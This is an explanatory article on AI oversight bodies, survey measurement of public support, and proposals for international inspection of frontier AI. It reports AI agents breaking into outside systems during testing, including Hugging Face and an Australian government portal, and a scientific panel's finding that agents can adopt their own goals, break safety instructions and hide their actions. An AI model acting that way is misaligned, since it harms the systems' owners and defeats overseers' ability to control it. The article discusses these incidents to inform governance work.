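# Public and expert attitudes to oversight bodies for advanced AI

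## What an AI oversight body is and how attitudes to it are measured

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the stronger ones that developers expect to follow. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An oversight body is any organisation whose job is to monitor such developers, whatever its powers. An oversight committee is a small group, appointed within a company or a government, that reviews reports and then advises or decides. A regulator is a public agency that can make or enforce binding rules. Some proposals call for international organisations that would answer to many states.

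Calls for AI oversight bodies increased in 2026 after several incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during testing, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Polls regularly find that more people support oversight than oppose it. It is harder to establish what those supporters want, because "oversight" can mean anything from a panel that writes reports to an agency that can take a model off the market, and because small changes in a survey question can change the results substantially.

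### The scale of powers

An oversight body's powers fall roughly into seven types. From least to most intrusive for a developer, they are advising, setting standards, testing models, demanding information, licensing, inspecting and ordering a halt.

An advisory body studies a problem and reports on it, but cannot enforce its recommendations. One example is the task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 under the name Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so agencies with existing legal powers would have to do any enforcing. Its leader, the Director of National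 Intelligence Jay Clayton, expects the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department to act on any wrongdoing, CNA reported in *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

Setting standards means writing down what a careful developer does, such as which dangers to test for before a release. A standard is binding only if a law or contract refers to it. A body that does testing goes further by running its own experiments on the model. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). CAISI works through agreements with the companies, so its access depends on their consent.

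An oversight body with the power to demand information does not depend on companies to volunteer it, at least for documents and incident reports. Whether disclosure should be mandatory is still under discussion in Washington. The Hindustan Times reported that the task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards.

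Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model. If a body can only test models, the developer may go ahead unless somebody with authority objects. Inspection lets the body's own staff check whether the developer's paperwork is true by visiting the site and looking at the records and equipment.

The strongest power is an order to halt, and the United States has already used something close to it. In June 2026 the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which in effect took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they returned (Fortune, 2026). The government used a trade law to do this, and no AI regulator gave the order. A halt could also take different physical forms. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling organisation,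 distinguishes three layers of control: access to the specialised chips that training requires, restrictions on a model already in service (such as withdrawing customers' access to it), and the power and network connections of the data centre.

The powers of real bodies do not follow this scale step by step. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which proposals for AI often cite as a model, carries out safeguards inspections to check the nuclear material that states have declared, but it cannot close a plant. If it finds a breach, its board reports the state to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do.

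| Kind of body | Plain example | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Company committee | A committee of a developer's board that receives safety and audit reports | Advises and demands information within the company; can stop a release only if the board has given it that authority |
| Outside auditor (evaluator) | METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own | Tests models, with the access a developer grants |
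| National regulator | The US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new drug | Nearly the whole scale, inside one country |
| International organisation | The IAEA | Sets standards, demands information and inspects; cannot order a halt |

In December 2026, most existing AI oversight is low on the scale. CAISI tests models by agreement. A June executive order gives the US government up to 30 days to review frontier models before release, but under a voluntary framework (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). Six companies have promised board committees and outside audits in a voluntary White House accord. A UN scientific panel on AI issued its first thematic brief in September (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The European Union has binding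 law in its AI Act, and so do some American states, including New York and California, which have both passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). A general system of federal oversight is still a proposal, most concretely in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. An international institution is also still a proposal. Leaders of about twenty governments asked UN members to "explore creating" one in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

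### Delegation, legitimacy and two kinds of support

When people set up any of these bodies, they delegate decisions to it, and it may not keep acting on their behalf. It may grow lazy or pursue its own aims. It may also come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a body has the right to decide, which is distinct from whether it decides well. A secretive panel of expert engineers, for example, might make good decisions that few people accept. A similar concern arose in August 2026, when the White House declined to publish its framework for evaluating AI models and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune. He objected to how the rules came about, so his complaint would stand even if the rules were good.

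Support for AI oversight in general differs from support for a particular oversight body. People can say they want AI companies watched without saying who should do it, with what powers or at whose expense. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collects British results that show this gap. In September 2023, 60% of respondents thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI. In another survey the paper cites, 68% of UK adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively. These results are compatible, because people can want more regulation and still doubt the government's ability to provide it. The 60% figure therefore does not by itself show support for a specific new agency.

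### Who answers

How pollsters recruit a survey's sample determines how far its results apply to the wider population. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses at random. An opt-in sample consists of people who have signed up to take surveys online, usually for small rewards, and any given citizen's chance of being included is unknown. Pollsters try to correct for this with quotas or by weighting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. The sample can still be unrepresentative on other traits, such as interest in technology.

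Most surveys about AI use opt-in samples. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% used online samples with some quota or adjustment, and 43% made no correction. The paper also cites a Pew Research Center finding that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls give bogus answers, which tend to be positive. These answers can inflate measured support for oversight, because polls usually count "yes" or "support" as being in favour.

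People also answer questions about things they have never considered. Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its polls, and in 2022 about 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about this person. A "don't know" option lets such people avoid giving an opinion they don't have, but Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of survey questions about AI offer one.

### What the question does to the answer

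The simplest format asks respondents whether they agree with a statement. Its weakness is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes this tendency as stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and recommends offering a choice between two statements instead.

In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts tested how much a question's wording can distort estimates of belief. They asked 53 questions across six surveys in the United States and China, each in two opposite versions. For example, some respondents saw the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others saw the statement that he had not. On most questions, the two versions gave different estimates of how many people believed the claim, and in the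 worst cases the original wording overstated belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

Their remedy is to average the results from two opposite wordings of a question. Let *p* be the share of people who really hold a view and *b* the amount acquiescence adds to agreement. The original wording gives *p* + *b*, and the reversed wording, where holding the view means disagreeing, gives *p* − *b*. The average is *p*, provided acquiescence is equally strong for both wordings. Suppose 80% of one group agree that a public agency should approve advanced AI models, while 64% of a matching group reject the statement that no agency should. The corrected support is 72%, and acquiescence accounts for the other 8 points of the original 80%.

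Hill and Roberts studied rumours and factual beliefs, so the largest distortions they found may not apply to policy opinions. But they suggest that people may tend to agree when they do not know how to respond, and few respondents are likely to have firm views on topics such as the inspection of AI data centres.

A forced-choice question makes people pick between stated alternatives, which removes the pull towards agreeing with a single statement. (Survey researchers also use "forced choice" for questions that require an answer on every item of a list, as opposed to "select all that apply".) But the answers depend on which alternatives are offered. In January 2002 Pew asked Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism" instead, only 33% did. Mentioning a drawback can change answers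 as much. In January 2003, 68% favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. So a forced choice between "safety standards" and "no regulation" shows which of the two people prefer, but not how they would weigh those standards against slower medical research or a higher tax bill.

A conjoint experiment measures how particular features of a proposal affect people's choices. Each respondent picks between two invented oversight bodies whose features a computer has drawn at random. One might be international, run by scientists and able to halt training, and the other national, run by officials and limited to testing. After thousands of such choices, researchers compare how often people picked bodies with and without a given feature. If bodies that can order a halt win 54% of the time and bodies that cannot win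 46%, the power to halt raises a body's chance of being picked by 8 percentage points on average, because the other features were assigned at random. The method is a poor measure of whether people want an oversight body at all, because they must always pick one of the two.

Public consultation surveys give respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for their view. The results describe opinion after the briefing, which may be more useful to know than opinion before it. But Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who later cite the results often don't mention the briefing.

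### A worked example: 1,007 voters

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in web panels over two days. It used forced choices, agree/disagree statements and support-or-oppose questions. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing.

The margin of error describes how far a result is likely to stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is

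margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *n* is the number of respondents and *p* the share giving an answer. The margin is widest at *p* = 0.5, so pollsters quote that case. With *n* = 1,007 it comes to 3.1 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute states 4.2.

The institute's report does not show how it calculated its 4.2-point margin of error, but weighting is the likely reason the margin is larger than the standard formula gives for a sample of this size. The institute weighted respondents on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to those who failed attention checks. When some answers count for much more than others, the result depends on fewer people. A simple random sample of about 545 people would have the same margin, so by this measure weighting reduced the poll's effective sample size by nearly half.

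The margin of error is larger for subgroups. The poll included about 339 Republicans. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of 5.3 points, or about 7 if weighting widens it as much as in the full sample. The margin for the difference between two parties of that size is about 10 points, so a 5-point gap between Republicans and Democrats could easily be noise.

The margin of error does not account for any bias in an opt-in panel, because the formula assumes random selection. In 2023 the institute had the polling company YouGov repeat a set of its questions word for word, and the results were close. This is some reassurance, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the two could share a bias. Question wording can matter more than sampling error. A sampling error of 4 points cannot overturn a 40-point lead, but a change of wording moved the Iraq result by 25 points.

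## The case for an international body

People who want an international body for advanced AI argue that the risks extend beyond the reach of any one country's laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also reached non-public files on his government's Medicare statistics portal, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* A government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. But the agent reached the files during OpenAI's own testing, which Australian regulators do not supervise.

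*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper advocating a treaty, argues that governments may be unable to protect their citizens from such risks unless they cooperate. The textbook chapter *International Governance* points out that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so even strict American rules would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

Competition between states makes the problem harder, because a government that suspects a rival of racing ahead has a reason to relax its own rules. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, describes the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Lee cites a Stanford estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one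 by only 2.7% in March 2026. An American slowdown could quickly reverse that lead.

In an invented example of the dilemma, each country gets 3 points if both are careful and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful country gets 0. Whatever the other country does, a country gets one more point by racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 point each.

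Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. The cheat can expect

4(1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 4 − 3*q*

points. That is less than the 3 points for staying careful whenever *q* is above one third, so inspection can deter cheating without being perfect. But if the country that races alone would gain 10 points instead of 4, the cheat can expect 10 − 9*q*, and inspectors must catch more than seven cheats in nine. Much of the disagreement about an international body turns on how large the prize for cheating is and how likely other countries are to notice in time.

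### From OpenAI's proposal to the September 2026 statement

The best-known early proposal came from the developer OpenAI. In May 2023 its Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about AI systems far more capable than those of the time. They expected the world to eventually need something like the IAEA. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help the authority find such projects. They wanted it to concentrate on threats to human survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

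Altman's more recent request was smaller and would not require inspectors. At the G7 summit in June 2026, he asked for an "international forum" that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

The UN started with institutions for research and discussion. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which delivered its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The advisers found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. China now uses this figure to win support, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). The advisers' recommendations included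 an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. They did not recommend an inspectorate, but they thought states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea of a stronger institution. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited other leaders partly by text message, and Canada's Mark Carney agreed to join within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

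In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

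Verification means checking that states and companies do what they have promised. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model is dangerous enough to need special attention, for example because it can find and exploit software flaws without human help. The leaders did not define any thresholds, and their statement is not binding and does not create an agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

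The original 22 signatures came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Besides Norway, Finland and Canada, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. By late October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to a summary of *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026).

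The absentees had different positions. President Trump told the UN that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". China did not sign but supports a role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global governance framework "at an early date", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, soon called for an international AI organisation to stop the best models from ending up in the hands of a few, as 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект* reported.

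Macron followed this with the Paris Call for AI Security on 9 November. Developers who signed it agreed to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations would cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would hold the non-sensitive results. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). British prime minister Andy Burnham took part and said he would make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

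### Barbados, and the dispute over who should be in charge

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called on member states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica (2026) reported that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to put these into practice. He wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, so countries could learn from each other. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

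Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the small states' case. She agreed in an interview that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said the ability to cut off a model should be a condition of buying it. A country the size of Barbados has little chance of winning such terms alone. Macron proposed setting terms collectively, arguing in a video message that AI companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets.

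Two days after the summit, a UN committee passed a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Mills reported that Russia had introduced the resolution. The EU objected even though the president of the European Commission had signed the September call, so a government could evidently want an international institution and still dislike this route to one.

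Supporters of international oversight disagree about where to put it. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb told Politico that he preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN but would keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because of the UN label. Støre told Politico that the G7 and G20 had a more focused approach than the UN. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body, and Singapore's foreign minister has raised the idea of a UN framework convention, the approach governments took to climate change. In July, China founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.

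Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, opposes a central body. He argues that only a network of organisations, each doing part of the work, can keep up with the pace of AI, and that governments should extend the network to more countries instead of consolidating it. A network is easier to start because it doesn't require a treaty, but no single organisation in it would be responsible for noticing that a country had trained a dangerous model in secret.

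The General Assembly will discuss AI at an informal meeting on 15 December, before the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027 and an AI summit in Geneva that June. The leaders who want an institution have four main precedents, in nuclear inspection, civil aviation, climate science and particle physics.

### Nuclear inspection

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The agency, founded in 1957, expanded its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the agency verify their compliance.

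A country that buys enriched uranium for a research reactor, for example, first signs a safeguards agreement that covers all the nuclear material on its territory. It then tells the agency what material it has and how the reactor is laid out, and reports each time material arrives, moves or leaves. Inspectors visit to count fuel elements, take measurements and compare the results with the country's records. They leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

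The inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For fresh material that could go straight into a weapon, it aims to detect a loss within about a month.

If the figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation and can request a special inspection. Its director general reports an unresolved case to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the board finds a breach, the case goes to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

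Under this procedure, inspectors detected North Korea's violation, but governments failed to stop it. In 1992 inspectors took samples that did not match the country's declaration of its plutonium. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and the board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. The council urged North Korea to comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

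An AI inspectorate would need an equivalent for each step. Specialised chips are the natural candidate for the scarce material, because developers need thousands of them for a training run, the long computation that produces a new model.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A state accepts checks on all its nuclear material | A state accepts checks on all its large stocks of AI chips |
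| Declaration | Quantities of material, designs of plants, every transfer | Serial numbers of chips, locations of data centres, planned training runs |
| Inspection | Counts, measurements, seals and cameras | Chip counts, power records, checks on what the chips have computed |
| Alarm | A significant quantity is missing | Enough chips are missing to train a model above the threshold |
| Referral | Board of Governors, then Security Council | A council of member states, which does not yet exist |

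It is possible to estimate how many missing chips should raise the alarm. The time a training run takes is

time = *C* / (*N* × *r*)

where *C* is the number of calculations in the run, *N* the number of chips and *r* the useful calculations that each chip performs per second. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ per second in practice. A run of that size would therefore occupy about 32,000 of these chips for three months. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need eight years. Newer chips are several times faster, so inspectors would have to count processing capacity and not just units.

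Counting a data centre's declared chips does not reveal whether they are running an existing model for customers (known as inference) or secretly training a new one. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the two apart. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run had produced each one. They could repeat a short stretch of that run to confirm the match. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would point to hidden training. The method depends on chips that record fingerprints reliably and on a register of chip owners, and both would require manufacturers' cooperation.

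The capability thresholds in the September statement add another difficulty. Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run in advance from the chips and electricity it will need, but they can't measure what the model can do until at least part of the training is over. An institution that convened states when a model reached a certain capability would need regular tests during training, or a limit on computing power as an early warning.

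### Civil aviation and the certification of states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel. It audits governments rather than inspecting airlines, to check whether each country has adequate aviation laws, a working aviation authority, qualified inspectors and the ability to fix problems. The audit teams visit the national authority and publish how far the country meets the standards. They issue a separate warning if they find a serious danger.

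ICAO's audits have force because other countries act on the findings. In 2015, ICAO flagged serious concerns about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States later downgraded Thailand under its own assessment programme, which stopped Thai airlines from adding American routes. Thailand reformed its aviation authority and recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

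Robert Trager and colleagues applied this idea to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), calling it "jurisdictional certification". An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how states regulate AI developers and certify the states that met them. Companies would deal only with their own national regulator. To give governments a trade incentive to regulate, member states would refuse imports whose supply chain included AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries AI chips and other essential inputs.

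Trager (2026) updated the proposal on 3 December in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China at present, but says governments could set up the standards body within months. His main precedent is now the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with one short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether countries' laws and regulators prevent financial crime, and puts countries that fail on grey and black lists. Banks often stop doing business with blacklisted countries. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

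Under Trager's plan, the standards could require states to make their companies accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. They could also ban models that pose severe biological risks and allow AI to develop its successors only under strict supervision. Members could enforce the standards through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands might withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, Germany precision optics, and South Korea memory chips. The body could get information from the companies that supply computing power and through agreements with leading developers.

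He argues that this avoids the hardest part of the nuclear model. American law is public, so inspectors don't need to visit California to learn whether it requires companies to report AI incidents. But to know whether companies obey the law, the body would depend on national regulators and on whatever data the cloud providers and developers handed over. Against a country determined to deceive, this is a weaker check than a visit to the data centre.

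The plan also relies on leverage that may be harder to find in AI than in finance. Banks fear blacklists largely because they could lose the ability to clear payments in dollars, so much of the system's strength comes from the United States. In AI, the United States is the leading developer and rejects global governance. Trager expects both Washington and Beijing to join if their trading partners do. LaForge and Orr similarly rely on middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members, which could together make access to their markets conditional on testing and independent audits. Two of the September signatories, Germany and the Netherlands, hold important positions in the chip supply chain, but neither has said it would cut off American customers over AI safety.

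### The climate panel and its counterpart for AI

An international body can also be limited to establishing the facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, conducts no research of its own. Scientists assess the published evidence, and governments approve the summary line by line. This approval process slows the work but leaves governments little room to dispute the findings afterwards.

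The UN General Assembly founded the AI counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by resolution on 26 August 2025 to give international talks a common base of evidence. Its 40 members come from all regions and began three-year terms in February 2026. They serve as individuals, so governments do not negotiate their conclusions. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Under the resolution, the panel covers only non-military AI, and its reports should inform policy without prescribing it.

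The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covered seven areas ranging from AI science and the economy to human rights and security. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

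The first thematic brief, in September, covered the Hugging Face break-in. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. The panel found all three in this incident. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating the uncertainty as reassurance.

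That brief appeared about two months after the incident, whereas a full IPCC assessment takes several years. Another, on 22 November, covered countries' ability to test AI in their own languages, since models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. The work is useful, but the panel has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, and any engagement by experts at frontier AI companies is voluntary. Guterres encouraged them to engage with the panel when he welcomed the September brief, Asianet Newsable reported.

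The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The dialogue lets these countries express their views, but it cannot make rules. Their priorities may differ from those of the states that host the developers. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces UN discussions of AI to 2013, when an expert on unlawful killings raised the subject of autonomous weapons. The interview also covers why developing countries see the dangers of AI differently from the few countries that lead its development.

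### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a model for countries to build AI together. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 because none could easily afford the largest accelerators alone. Members pay according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

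To copy it, governments would pool money and chips, recruit researchers from the member countries and let a council decide what to build. Proposals differ on the laboratory's purpose. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues described a safety project that would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models, which few universities can afford. Companies would keep building their own models. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published the same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else.

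The exclusive version would end the race between its members, who would share whatever the laboratory produced. It would still need nuclear-style inspections to make sure that nobody was secretly training a rival model. It would also concentrate enormous power in one institution, so the council's voting rules would matter far more than they do at CERN. Unlike physics results, the weights of a dangerous model would not be safe to publish. AI companies also have products and investors to protect, whereas nobody had a business in particle colliders when governments founded CERN.

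More modest forms of sharing have wider support. Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies fund regional pools of processors, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. This would help countries use and test AI without giving them any control over the leading developers.

### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Supporters of an international body cite the IAEA more than any other precedent, and it is also the one critics attack most. Unlike uranium, software can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once someone steals or publishes the weights, inspectors cannot account for every copy.

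Supporters can reply that an inspectorate would mainly monitor the production of new models, which requires equipment that, unlike a finished model, can't be stored on a drive. Running a model for millions of users also takes many chips. This only partly answers the objection, because a small group can misuse a stolen model with far fewer chips than training it took. That risk strengthens the case for checks before release and strict security at developers.

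Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a commentary by members of a research group that studied a global pause in training, argues in detail that chips are scarce enough to play the role uranium plays in nuclear oversight. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. The commentary concedes that nobody may notice a small model training on one computer. But to go well beyond current frontier models, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing ordinary inference.

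The same group proposes changing the chips to make the checking easier. Factories would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make only chips designed to run approved models. As the older chips wore out, nobody would have the hardware to train a frontier model in secret. Scientists could keep some training chips in internationally governed "preserves", similar to the joint laboratory but smaller.

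A serious disadvantage of controlling chips is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb changes little from year to year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years, so a training run that once took 32,000 chips would take 500. The Mint writers think a pause could last a decade or more but say the length depends on these gains. An inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold and checking smaller sites. Its task would be easier if it concentrated on the most advanced models of the day, which still need very large fleets of chips.

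Iraq is the standard example of what inspectors can miss. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb at sites it had not declared, and in other buildings at Tuwaitha itself. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider access. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could miss undeclared work in the same way.

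The agency changed its methods as a result. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, which most states have since accepted, countries provide more information, and inspectors can visit undeclared locations at short notice and take swabs to test for traces of nuclear material. The AI version would combine chip sales records, satellite images, whistleblowers and short-notice visits. Critics doubt that this would work in China. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that AI development emits no gases for satellites to detect and that an authoritarian government would not let inspectors verify anything. It concludes that an agreement would slow only the United States.

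A data center with 100,000 H100 chips draws around 150 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 homes, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from above. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training models or running them, however, so inspectors would need to get inside. The Soviet Union set a precedent for a closed country when it accepted American inspectors at its missile sites under a 1987 treaty, but both sides wanted that agreement. The American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed only on a hotline for AI incidents.

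Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself failed, because there were five recognised nuclear powers when it took effect and four more countries have the bomb now, and because the countries that held back did so mostly under American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. The problem was therefore mainly that inspection did not apply to these countries, rather than that it failed to detect their bombs. That is still a warning for AI, because the two most important states might stay out of an agreement. But nine is far fewer than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the treaty and how much to American protection.

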